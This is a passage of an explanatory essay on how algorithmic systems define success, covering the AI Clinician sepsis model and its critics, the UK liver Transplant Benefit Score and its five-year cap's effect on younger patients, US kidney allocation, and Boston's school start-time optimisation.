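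For this calculation, the researchers assumed that the policy gives its recommended treatment 99% of the time and some other treatment 1% of the time. If doctors would give a particular treatment half the time, a step where the patient received it multiplies the patient's weight by 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98 when the policy recommends it. When the policy recommends something else and divides its 1% equally among the 24 other treatments, the step multiplies the weight by only about 0.0008. A single mismatch therefore leaves the patient with about 1/2,400 of the weight that a match would have given. As a result, the estimate depends mostly on the few patients whose doctors happened to do nearly everything the system would have recommended.

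For the hospitals outside Boston, the method's estimates were 84.5 for the AI Clinician's policy and 56.9 for the doctors', on a scale from −100 to 100. The policy recommended less fluid on average and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients would have received a vasopressor 30% of the time, compared with 17% in reality.

Mortality was also lowest among patients whose actual doses had been close to the recommended ones. This is weak evidence that the recommendations save lives, because doctors may give doses closer to the recommended ones when patients are easier to treat. The comparison also averages doses over the whole stay, so, as the researchers later acknowledged, a patient who received a litre more than recommended and then a litre less counts as a perfect match.

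### The critics and the reply

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) challenged the result. They pointed out that a policy of giving no fluid and no vasopressor usually scored higher than the doctors, which suggested a flaw in the scoring. They also objected to the four-hour steps, to a reward that ignored blood pressure, and to vasopressors for patients with normal blood pressure.

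In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues explained that the no-treatment policy scored highly because the method could evaluate it only on patients who received no treatment, and they were the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician did not benefit in this way, because it would then have recommended mostly no treatment, but it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. This explains the critics' example well, but it also confirms that a policy can score highly because of which patients' treatment happened to match it. A policy that recommends more drugs could still benefit from a less obvious selection of patients.

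In their reply, the researchers defended the 90-day reward on medical grounds. In earlier trials, treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels in the short term had sometimes led to worse survival. The researchers added that senior doctors often warn junior ones against treating patients just to make the numbers look good. They conceded that four hours was "quite coarse" and called it an initial compromise between the available data and how quickly patients change.

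They answered that low doses of vasopressor might also help patients with normal blood pressure, and that doctors' current practice was not a gold standard. They wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" for use on patients and might have learned some incorrect decisions.

They also believed their approach could reduce the large variation between doctors and narrow the possible actions to "a more rational set of choices". As evidence that the system avoids unusual advice, they reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had given the recommended treatment at least 5% of the time. In the other 237 states, doctors had given it less often. A treatment could meet the 5% threshold even if doctors had chosen something else 95% of the time.

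The set of choices is narrower mainly because the researchers selected two treatments, grouped the doses and removed rare options. These steps are reasonable ways to make the calculation possible, but they are not evidence that the remaining choices are more rational than the ones left out.

Other scientists could at least contest these decisions, because the researchers published their code and used databases that outsiders can apply to use. Jeter and colleagues used their own model and 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. Because they did not repeat the original analysis exactly, their results cannot show whether the original results are reproducible. Patients and their families had no comparable way to question the reward.

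In a later pilot study, *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal (2020) showed ten patients' records to three intensive care consultants, who entered the doses they would give and how uncertain they were. For vasopressors, 23% of the AI Clinician's doses fell outside the limits of all three consultants, compared with 3% of the doses the patients had received. For fluid, the figures were 10% and 13%. Li and colleagues also tested a newer model, which could recommend any dose and took account of the patient's history. Only 3% of its doses fell outside the limits for either treatment. Three consultants are too few for firm conclusions, but the comparison suggests that some of the strange advice came from the way the 2018 model represented patients and doses.

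### How far the recommendations move

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) tested how much a specification matters by changing one part at a time, using data from 7,956 sepsis patients in the Boston database. Their model also had 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, but it used a neural network in place of the 750 groups.

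Their starting version used one-hour steps and included past treatment in the patient's state. Its short-term reward was the change from one step to the next in the patient's predicted risk of dying within 30 days. The long-term alternatives combined survival time and an end-of-stay organ failure score in varying proportions.

| Change from the starting version | What happened to the recommendations |
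|---|---|
| Past treatment left out of the state | A vasopressor at every step, with average doses up 1.6 to 1.8 times for vasopressors and 1.7 to 3.1 times for fluid |
| Four-hour steps | A vasopressor 40% more often, and fluid alone 34% less often |
| Long-term reward | High doses of fluid more often; in one version, the maximum dose 40% of the time |
| A similar type of network to summarise the patient's history | Fluid much more often |
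| Different random starting values | Different use of vasopressors, with about the same estimated value |

Lu and colleagues explain the effect of leaving past treatment out of a model. Two patients may have the same blood pressure even though one has already received several litres of fluid. More fluid could flood that patient's lungs, but a model without the treatment history cannot tell the two apart. Doctors also tend to hold back from patients who have already had a lot of treatment, and those patients tend to do worse, so without the history, holding back looks harmful. Three earlier neural-network models for sepsis left this history out.

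The type of network is harder to reason about, because the two types do much the same job and no medical or statistical argument favours either. Yet this choice changed how other choices affected the recommendations. With four-hour steps, one network recommended high doses of vasopressor more often, while the other recommended high doses of fluid more often. The random starting values involve no medical judgement. When several different policies have about the same estimated value, the data and the reward do not determine which one a hospital should follow.

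These comparisons show that defensible specifications can produce very different prescriptions from the same records. They count how often each version of a model recommends each treatment across all patients, so two versions with the same totals could still recommend different treatments for individual patients. The comparisons do not establish which version is best, and they do not measure the AI Clinician itself, whose 48 variables included treatment already received.

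Some tendencies persist whichever measurements a model is given. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* compares policies learned from different sets of measurements, including one without laboratory values. Doctors gave neither treatment about 25% of the time, and every learned policy recommended this less often.

### What clinicians did with the advice

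In a hospital, a doctor would decide whether to follow the model's recommendation, and might know what the model leaves out. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the AI Clinician from a newer version of the Boston database and showed its advice to 24 intensive care clinicians at an American hospital group. Each clinician thought aloud while deciding how to treat four real patients. They saw no advice for the first patient and increasingly detailed explanations of the advice for the other three. The researchers chose cases in which the advice differed from what doctors had most often done.

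The clinicians chose the recommended combination in about 42% of decisions, compared with 33% when they had not seen the recommendation. More explanation made them rate the system as more useful but had no clear effect on how often they followed it. For seven clinicians, the advice had no apparent influence on any decision. Three followed it completely in some cases and overrode it in others, and two accepted at least part of it every time. The remaining twelve did what the researchers called "negotiating". They might accept the fluid but not the vasopressor, change a dose, or postpone part of the plan.

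In much of this negotiation, clinicians reintroduced what the specification had removed. One agreed with a small dose of vasopressor but wanted to give fluid first and wait a couple of hours, a sequence that the system could not represent. Others said that four hours was too long to commit to a risky treatment. The dose ranges were also a problem. Most four-hour steps in the records involved little fluid, so dividing the doses into equal quarters had produced very small amounts. One participant compared a recommendation of 75 millilitres over four hours to "sprinkling water on her".

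Eleven of the clinicians wanted to examine the patient before deciding. They mentioned ultrasound, or raising the patient's legs to see whether more fluid was likely to help. The model had no results from such tests and could not recommend them, because the only actions available to it were doses. The clinicians themselves had only the records and a short description, so the study shows what they would have looked for but not how the findings would have changed their decisions.

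Eight of them expected the system to follow the usual guidelines, and some lost confidence when it recommended vasopressors before fluid. Their doubts may have been justified, but some evidence favours early vasopressors. Doctors cannot tell from a recommendation alone whether it reflects a real pattern in thousands of records or arises because the model lacks a fact that any doctor in the room would know.

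### Newer models and the missing trial

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, studied the much narrower question of when to add a second drug, vasopressin, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. Doctors may add it but have little guidance on timing. The researchers used reinforcement learning on data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to find a rule, then evaluated it mainly on records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

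Each hour, the system can choose only whether to start vasopressin. The state includes the patient's basic characteristics and 14 measurements that change over time. The reward is a weighted combination of survival in hospital, blood pressure, organ function, blood lactate and norepinephrine dose.

The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while doctors started it in 31%. Patients whose treatment matched the rule had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients. When Kalimouttou and colleagues used two-hour steps, or gave every part of the reward the same weight, the results were no longer statistically significant. The choice of reward may also favour vasopressin directly. Vasopressin reduces the need for norepinephrine, so if the reward gives points for a lower norepinephrine dose, as it presumably does, starting vasopressin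 adds points almost by definition.

Doctors may also have had unrecorded reasons for their decisions. The data did not include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control. An unrecorded factor would have to raise both the chance of following the rule and the chance of dying by more than 45% to explain the whole difference in deaths.

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested a different kind of model. It finds the 100 most similar moments in past patients' records, groups them by the treatment that followed, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. It looks for the best next treatment and does not plan a sequence. Its 12 options include diuretics, which remove fluid from the body. The AI Clinician could not recommend them.

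| | AI Clinician (2018) | Vasopressin rule (2025) | Similar-patient model (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time step | 4 hours | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Patient's state | One of 750 groups | Basic characteristics and 14 changing measurements | Similarity to past patients |
| Options | 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses | Start vasopressin or not | 12 combinations of fluid or diuretics with vasopressors |
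| Success | Survival to 90 days | Survival in hospital and four short-term measures | Survival in hospital |
| Discount factor | 0.99 per 4 hours | 0.99 per hour | None in choosing a treatment |

The first two models use the same discount factor, but over 72 hours a reward keeps 83% of its value with four-hour steps and only 48% with one-hour steps. None of the three models counts disability among survivors. The vasopressin study had no information on survivors' later mental and physical abilities.

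None of these studies tested a learned policy on current patients. Kalimouttou and colleagues want randomised trials before anyone uses their rule at the bedside. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the researchers plan to introduce it in clinical settings. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care doctor, told CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

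FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes a Cleveland Clinic pilot trial for about 300 adults. Software in the hospital's record system randomly assigns patients to early vasopressin or the usual timing. The trial can test whether starting earlier helps, but not whether the learned rule picks the right moment for each patient.

Sivaraman and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on the 2026 model, using written cases rather than patients. On past records, the model's advice had scored better than doctors' decisions overall, but not for patients with abnormal results in several organ systems or those whose plausible treatments differed widely. The researchers therefore gave 228 American critical care physicians a selection from six complex cases, after five experts had rated every possible treatment. The physicians could choose plans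 that the model could not recommend, such as giving some fluid and starting a vasopressor only if the patient did not respond.

Without advice, the physicians chose one of the experts' top-rated treatments 47.1% of the time. With a single recommendation from the model, they did so 56.3% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have chosen a top-rated treatment 31.8% of the time. When the advice was poor, many chose a plan one step away from it, such as the same fluid with a different level of vasopressor. These plans were much more likely to be top-rated than plans further away.

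The physicians' own judgement thus made up for some of the model's weaknesses, at least when measured against five experts' opinions. But seeing a recommendation also made them more likely to choose exactly that treatment (26.8% versus 8.0% without advice), and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor.

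## Organ offers in Britain and the United States: years of life as the measure of success

The AI Clinician never chose a dose for a patient in hospital, and a doctor could have ignored it if it had. The formula that ranks people waiting for a liver in the United Kingdom has far more influence. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body responsible for organ donation, introduced it in March 2018 as part of its National Liver Offering Scheme. When a liver becomes available, software calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each eligible patient in the country:

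score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

Both predictions stop after five years, so neither can exceed 1,826 days. The patient with the highest score receives the first offer, and if that patient's doctors decline it, the offer goes to the next patient.

The action set here is the list of eligible patients, and the score is the success criterion. Under the rules in NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the software uses 16 facts about the patient, such as age, blood test results and the size of any tumour, and six about the donor. The rules also contain constraints, such as that a patient's weight must be within 20 kilograms of the donor's.

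Many livers are not allocated by this ranking. People whose liver has suddenly failed and patients who need several organs are considered before it is used. The score also covers only donors who die after a brain injury. When a donor dies because the heart has stopped, the local transplant centre gets the liver and its doctors choose the patient. Figures in NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* suggest that the score determined the recipient in a little over a third (2,389 of 6,623) of the transplants that UK surgeons carried out with livers from deceased donors between March 2018 and September 2025.

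### Who chose benefit, and why five years

NHSBT set up a working unit in November 2013 to compare ways of offering livers to adults who were not emergency cases. Its instructions were to recommend the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list.

The British Liver Trust, a charity, has explained to patients that a system for allocating livers can have one of three goals. A system based on need puts the sickest people first, so fewer die waiting, but recipients may not live as long afterwards. One based on utility favours those who would live longest with the new liver and leaves the sickest to wait. One based on benefit ranks people by the extra days of life a transplant would bring, combining the other two goals. The Trust adds that benefit is the hardest of these to check, because it depends on predicting how long someone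 would live both with and without a transplant.

Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* how the designers compared three ways of ranking patients. The designers used the national transplant registry to build one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. They then simulated who in a separate set of patients would have received each liver if patients were ranked by the first model's predictions, the second's, or the difference between the two. They judged the results by deaths on the waiting list and years of life, and ranking by the difference gave the best results. In November 2014 the working unit recommended this method to the Liver Advisory Group, which advises NHSBT on allocation.

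Transplant doctors dominate that group. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups* give one vote to each of the seven transplant centres and one to a representative for children. The chair, who also comes from the profession, has a casting vote. The terms list no patient members, although NHS Blood and Transplant did discuss the principles of its policies with patient groups at annual meetings.

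The instructions to the working unit set deaths and years of survival as the measures before anyone ran a simulation. Both are totals, so they do not show who gains and who loses. The unit could also have compared how each system shared livers between age groups, but it was not instructed to do so.

The five-year limit had a more practical origin. *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, quotes the developers' explanation that "data were readily available" for five years of follow-up but not for longer periods. A lack of records thus determined how many years of a patient's future the algorithm would count, much as dealers' missing records had pushed CarCorp towards credit scores.

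### Two patients who are equally ill

Researchers later calculated scores for 1,808 patients whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed between 2002 and 2023, filling in missing details with representative synthetic data. They compared patients aged 25 to 49 with those aged 60 or over. The two groups had equally severe liver disease, as measured by UKELD, but very different scores.

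| Median | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Subtracting the median prediction without a transplant from the median prediction with one gives 712 days for the younger group and 1,336 for the older one, close to the median scores in the last row. Of the roughly 624-day gap between the groups, 598 days come from the prediction without a transplant and 26 from the prediction with one. About 96% of the older group's advantage therefore comes from greater need, and almost none from how well the new liver would work for them.

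This happens because nearly everyone comes close to the five-year maximum after a transplant. About 85% of recipients survive five years, so Narayanan and colleagues estimate that most groups of patients can expect about four and a half years within the limit. The admission rules probably narrow the differences further, because everyone on the waiting list is expected to live at least five years after a transplant, according to the British Liver Trust. A prediction that stops at five years can hardly distinguish between these patients. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need, even though its main advantage over the previous system was supposed to be that it accounted for survival after the transplant.

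The limit also caps a younger patient's score. A patient predicted to live 861 days without a transplant can score at most 1,826 − 861 = 965, even if the new liver would last for 50 years. That is well below the older group's median of 1,317.

Two invented patients show how much the time horizon matters. The younger one would live 2.4 years without a transplant and 30 years with one. The older one would live 0.7 years without one and 12 years with one. For simplicity, both live exactly as long as predicted.

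| Years counted | Younger patient's gain | Older patient's gain | First offer goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 | 4.3 | Older |
| 10 | 7.6 | 9.3 | Older |
| 20 | 17.6 | 11.3 | Younger |
| Whole life | 27.6 | 11.3 | Younger |

The order of the two patients changes when the horizon reaches 13.7 years. Extending it from five years to ten would not change their order, because both would live past ten years with a transplant. Lifetimes vary, so on an actual waiting list the order could change at a shorter or longer horizon, but a modest extension would not necessarily help younger patients much.

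The predictions may still be accurate, since an older person with a failing liver may well die sooner than a younger one with the same blood results. But the Edinburgh researchers warned that biases in waiting-list data might make the predictions less accurate. As in the sepsis records, patients drop out of the data when they receive the treatment, and they differ from those who remain.

A patient group had warned of the age effect in 2015, three years before the scheme began. In comments that Narayanan and colleagues reproduce, it said that "capping survival at five years" would understate how much younger patients could gain. It pointed out that people who die younger lose more years of life, and that a long wait can damage a young person's career and chance of having a family. It also noted that children had some priority for small livers, whereas young adults had to compete with everyone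 else.

NHSBT had received the warning through official channels, but it kept the limit at launch and in a later revision. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the developers may not have realised how large the effect would be. They note that even Allen and colleagues, who discuss several limitations of the score in 2024, do not mention that the limit moves younger patients down the list. NHSBT's public explanations emphasised the facts that go into the score much more than the quantity it predicts. Someone checking those facts for unfairness would have found age among them, but would have had no reason to suspect the five-year limit.

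### Longer predicted survival with cancer

The prediction of survival without a transplant had a different fault. The developers had used separate data, and so separate models, for patients with and without liver cancer. Adding a tumour to a patient without cancer, with everything else unchanged, raised the predicted survival. Longer predicted survival without a transplant lowers the score, and patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score in its first three years.

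Each model could look reasonable by itself. Narayanan and colleagues think that the people in the cancer data may have been younger or healthier in other ways, and that the fault stayed hidden because it showed only when simulated patients were run through both models. The scheme's monitors did notice the effects, and *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2020), a paper by NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) for the Liver Advisory Group, records their concern about the number of offers to patients with liver cancer. The group had agreed to update the models regularly because the scheme had started in 2018 with models from 2014. NHSBT changed the estimates in October 2022. A few months later, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, The Lancet, 2023) argued for more transparency.

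Raj and colleagues replied in the same journal. Their argument, as summarised in a reader's comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, is that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. This could justify giving some cancer patients a lower priority, but it does not explain why a tumour should lengthen the predicted life of an otherwise identical patient. The commenter also mentions that MELD, the severity score the critics prefer, has its own difficulties with cancer.

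In May 2023, after discussion in two of the committees, NHSBT manually set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer, although the effect was statistically significant in the data.

### One liver in ten by lottery

Some people need a transplant for reasons that have little effect on their predicted survival. A response by several charities described a patient whose liver disease caused constant itching. She could hardly sleep or hold down a job, and feared that doctors would detain her under mental health law before she got a transplant. Under the score, she might have waited indefinitely behind people who were closer to death.

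NHSBT places patients like her on a separate list for what it calls variant syndromes. When a liver reaches the stage at which the score would apply, the software picks one of the two lists at random. It has a 90% chance of picking the main list, where the score ranks the patients, and a 10% chance of picking the variant list, where the patient who has waited longest comes first. By September 2025 the software had sent 4,419 livers to the main list and 491 to the variant list.

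The 10% reflects how many people join the variant list in a year, and NHSBT reviews it regularly. With a single formula for everyone, somebody would have had to decide how many days of life a year of unbearable itching is worth. The lottery avoids that comparison by giving each group its own success criterion and a fixed share of the livers. The share is still a value judgement, but patients can read it in the rules and dispute it.

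### What the scheme has achieved

The best evidence for the scheme is Allen and colleagues' finding that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years. Patients also lived longer from the day they joined the list, and survival after a transplant did not get worse. These were the goals the working unit had received in 2013.

NHSBT's later figures are less clear. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. About 950 adults join in a typical year, so the difference between 6% and 10% is nearly 40 people. But the highest figure under the new scheme is slightly above those under the old one, and part of the period fell during the pandemic.

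A before-and-after comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the score, because NHSBT replaced regional offers with national ones at the same time, in 2018. A very sick patient in a region with few donors could then receive a liver from anywhere in the country. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that any lives saved were due to this change, or to a better measure of need, rather than to the prediction of survival after a transplant.

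There is also a good argument for the age effect. After the scheme started, more livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones, and death rates on the waiting list became equal across age groups. If fairness means that everyone on the list should face the same risk of dying before a liver arrives, the scheme made allocation fairer. The 2015 patient group could accept every number in the Edinburgh study and still disagree, because it thought fairness also depends on how many years of life a person stands to lose.

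NHSBT has also disputed a claim by Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, who told the Financial Times that no patient under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. A spokesperson said that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three financial years, having been identified as the patients who would benefit most. Another 285 in that age group had received transplants by other routes.

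Those figures show that Trivedi's claim was too strong, but the reply omitted the number of younger patients waiting, so the figures cannot establish whether those patients had an equal chance. In the Edinburgh study, many younger patients needed a UKELD score above 60, indicating very severe disease, to reach the level at which an offer became likely. An older patient could reach that level with a score below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list. NHSBT's own data are consistent with a shift towards older people. After 2018, the ages of people receiving livers from brain-injured donors changed significantly, but the ages of people joining the list did not.

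### Patients who tried to contest it

Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, found out by accident that a formula would rank her. Her liver doctors knew little about the score and could not override it, and she had no way to appeal. When she asked the National Health Service for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her she would not understand. Narayanan and colleagues recount her story from the Financial Times investigation of November 2023.

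She eventually found a web calculator by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist who was also one of the critics in The Lancet. By entering different details, she could see how the score treated people of different ages without needing the equations. A patient mainly wants to know what a system does with a particular case, and a calculator can show that even if the model is complicated.

Transplant centres still allocate some livers themselves, outside the score. PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (a bile duct disease often diagnosed in young adults), values this discretion because these patients tend to wait longer than others and the centres can partly make up for it. The charity wants centres to keep allocating these livers until NHSBT has shown that a new system is fair.

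NHSBT opened a formal review of the scheme and asked patients for their views. In April 2025, seven patient organisations issued a joint response, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), which 103 people signed within a week. The organisations asked NHSBT to have the algorithm independently reviewed, explain it clearly, reconsider the weight it gives to age, and look beyond five years now that more data exist. They also asked whether the 2022 change had helped patients with cancer.

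The patient organisations also asked for quality of life on the waiting list to count. One patient had waited more than three years, lost their job and spent the days asleep on the sofa. The score counted each of those days as equal to a healthy one, so it undervalued the transplant. Narayanan and colleagues warn that adjusting years of life for their quality can put disabled people at a disadvantage. This happens when a formula gives less credit for the years after treatment if the patient will still be disabled. The patient organisations, by contrast, wanted people who suffer more while waiting to move up the list. A new formula could have either effect, depending on how it includes quality of life.

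The review committee presented draft recommendations in September 2025. As PSC Support's *NLOS* reports them, they include:

- a score based on need, with quality of life and other clinical factors added to the severity of the disease;
- no use of age as an unadjusted variable;
- an appeals process for patients;
- a calculator that lets people work out their own priority.

The committee also wanted clearer objectives for the scheme and a single system for all patients, with extra points for certain conditions, which would end the lottery. It had found that changes agreed by advisers had still not been made after more than five years. PSC Support endorsed most of the committee's proposals but insisted that need should mean more than the risk of death.

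Ranking patients by need would be a smaller change than it sounds, because the second half of the score contributes so little. It would bring the stated goal into line with what the formula mostly measures. It could also weaken the effect of age, since the liver programmes in the United States and in Eurotransplant, an organ exchange for Germany and several other European countries, rank patients by severity and do not favour older ones. But it would abandon the original aim of counting the years that a transplant adds, which the 2015 patient group wanted NHSBT to do properly.

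The review was complete by the end of 2025. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe was one of the critics in The Lancet, and Mumford is NHSBT's head of transplant statistics. Doug Thorburn, whom Manas thanks for the review, co-wrote the 2024 paper defending the scheme. People from both sides of the argument have therefore shaped the new specification. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025), the statisticians were working out what effects the recommendations would have. NHSBT has also recruited patient partners for its advisory groups, which now need them for a quorum.

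Age has since caused a similar dispute over hearts. Children in the UK had been waiting five times as long as adults for a heart transplant, because the rules placed them behind adults when a donor was 16 or older. After pressure from families and doctors, NHSBT announced on 2 December 2026 that it would give children much higher priority for suitable adult hearts from the following week (The News International, *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash*, 2026).

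Wider consultation would not necessarily produce a criterion that everyone accepts. In *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, Drezga‐Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) asked 172 UK adults which predictions should influence who gets a liver. More than three-quarters would use a prediction that someone will drink less alcohol in future. Only 21% would count a person's expected contribution to society, one of the reasons the 2015 patient group gave for favouring younger patients. The survey was small and online, but it suggests that patients and the wider public would not always want the same formula.

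### American kidneys and the opposite complaint

In the United States, older patients stood to lose from a formula based on years of life. David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes the attempt to replace the rules for allocating kidneys from deceased donors, which had relied heavily on waiting time. The transplant network's experts proposed a formula called Life Years From Transplant. Like the British score, it subtracted expected survival without a transplant from expected survival with one, but it counted survival over the rest of a person's life, so a 30-year-old could gain decades and a 65-year-old could not.

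Patients and doctors objected to this at a public meeting in Dallas in 2007, and the network gave up the idea of ranking everyone by years gained. A later proposal would have reserved most kidneys for patients within 15 years of the donor's age, but the network dropped that too after federal officials pointed to age discrimination law.

The system that took effect in December 2014 gives expected survival a much smaller role. The 20% of kidneys likely to last longest go first to the 20% of patients likely to live longest after a transplant. For most other patients, waiting time matters more, with extra priority for people whose immune systems would reject most kidneys. Waiting time now runs from the start of dialysis, even if the patient joined the list later, which helps people whose doctors were slow to refer them.

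Public participation thus changed the success criterion. Years of life went from being the main basis of the ranking to deciding the order for about a fifth of the kidneys. Narayanan and colleagues conclude from Robinson's account that participation can reveal flaws the developers did not expect and make people more willing to accept the result. But they also point out that the process took ten years, during which a far worse system stayed in place. Some patients who would have benefited from better rules in 2008 could no longer benefit in 2014.

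Britain also had public input, so consultation alone does not explain the difference. Timing may be part of the explanation, since Americans objected while the formula was still a proposal, whereas the British patient group commented in 2015, after the working unit had recommended its choice. The American critics could also appeal to a specific law. The effect of a whole-life formula on older people is also easy to see from its name, while the effect of a five-year limit on younger people has to be calculated.

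The United States has since moved towards scores that combine several goals. In March 2023 the network began to rank lung patients by a single score that adds up points for medical urgency, expected survival and other factors, and it planned a similar system for kidneys. Whoever sets the kidney points would have to weigh a longer expected life against another year on dialysis.

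## Boston's school timetable: an optimised plan that parents rejected

In 2017, Boston Public Schools set out to change the hours of its 125 schools and had to weigh very different goals against each other. A 1990 policy had split the schools into three groups, starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, and required the groups to rotate through these start times every five years. The district never enforced the rotation, so most schools still had the start time they received in 1990.

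*From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) reports that 74% of high school students started before 8:00, although American paediatricians recommend 8:30 or later for teenagers. Poorer students were more likely than others to start before 7:30. A third of elementary school pupils finished after 4:00.

Buses made the timetable hard to change. The district staggers start times so that one bus can serve up to three schools in a morning, and it spent more than a tenth of its $1 billion budget on transport. Staff drew the routes by hand and could not work out what a different timetable would cost.

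In spring 2017, the district offered $15,000 in prizes for software to plan both the routes and the start times. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, points out in *Defining Equity in Algorithmic Change* (The Regulatory Review) that the competition was entirely technical and included nothing about tools that would let the public question the model. Bertsimas, a professor at MIT, and his doctoral students Delarue and Martin won both parts.

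### The routes, which Boston adopted

The routing software takes start times as given. It assigns pupils to stops within walking distance, joins the stops into trips, and combines trips to different schools into a schedule for each bus. Constraints limit how long a child can ride and require suitable buses for wheelchair users. The software's plan used 530 buses, compared with 650 in the manual plan.

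The district took only 50 buses off the road in the first year because it wanted a smooth transition. The team put the saving at almost $5 million, and the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. According to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, the district used the software again the following year.

The new routes changed children's buses and stops but not their school hours. By accepting less than half of the possible reduction, the district had also, in effect, counted sudden change as a drawback, which it did not do with the start times.

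### One start time for each school

The second model picks one start time for each school from a list of permitted times, such as every ten minutes from 7:30 to 9:30. Planning every bus route for every possible timetable would have taken far too long, so the team used a proxy for transport costs. It scores how well one bus could serve two trips in succession:

score = −(T − gap) ÷ T

The gap is the time between the end of the first trip and the start of the second, and T is the longest gap that still counts as useful. If T were 40 minutes, a 10-minute gap would score −0.75. The score is 0 if the gap is longer than T or if one bus cannot serve both trips. The model minimises the total, so lower scores are better. For each pair of schools, the team summed the scores of all their trips. It also included a term that spreads schools across the morning, because the scores alone produced too few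 early and late starts.

The other goals enter as further penalties. In simplified form, the model minimises:

w₁ × bus cost + w₂ × early high school starts + w₃ × late elementary finishes + further goals, each with its own weight

Equity can be one of these goals. The team's formula takes the average penalty in each of two groups of schools and squares the difference. If schools in poorer areas average 0.6 and those in richer areas 0.4, the equity penalty is 0.04. The equity penalty is zero whenever the two averages are equal, whether both are 0.4 or both are 0.9, so it measures equality between the groups and not how good their times are.

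Bertsimas and colleagues write that the district sets both the goals and the weights. They explored tens of thousands of trade-offs for the district but do not report the weights used in the final plan.

### How the district chose the goals

In autumn 2016, Boston Public Schools asked parents and school staff to rate start times from 7:00 to 9:30, at 15-minute intervals, on a scale of 1 to 7. *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), the district's presentation to the committee that governs the schools, reports responses from 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff. The team rescaled the answers so that each person's favourite time scored 1 and their least favourite 0. The district chose to give parents' answers twice the weight of staff answers.

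Start times between 8:00 and 8:30 were the most popular, but people at the same school disagreed widely, and each extra point in the average score could require dozens of buses. The district therefore stopped treating the average preference as a goal and turned to broader aims. This was reasonable given the lack of agreement on the best time for each school, but that disagreement did not make all times equally acceptable, and most parents had not asked for very early starts.

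The district drew four aims from its meetings and other consultation: later starts for high schools, fewer elementary schools finishing after 4:00, priority for schools with many special-needs pupils, and lower transport costs, with the savings going to classrooms. It wanted to achieve all four equitably. Goodman reports that administrators told the committee these aims had taken precedence over others, including "minimizing overall change in the system". The model could have included that aim, since one option the team explored with the district was a penalty for moving a school away from its current time.

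In early December 2017, the mayor-appointed committee unanimously approved a policy requiring future timetables to optimise the chosen criteria. The district then published a time for each school.

| | Existing timetable | Proposed timetable |
|---|---|---|
| High school students starting before 8:00 | 74% | 6% |
| Elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 | 33% | 15% |
| Students starting between 8:00 and 9:00 | 39% of white students, the only group for whom this was the most common slot | About 54% in each major racial group |

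The figures in the last row come from Goodman's second essay, *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). The team expected the plan to make up to $18 million available for classrooms, while Goodman puts the potential saving at up to $15 million a year.

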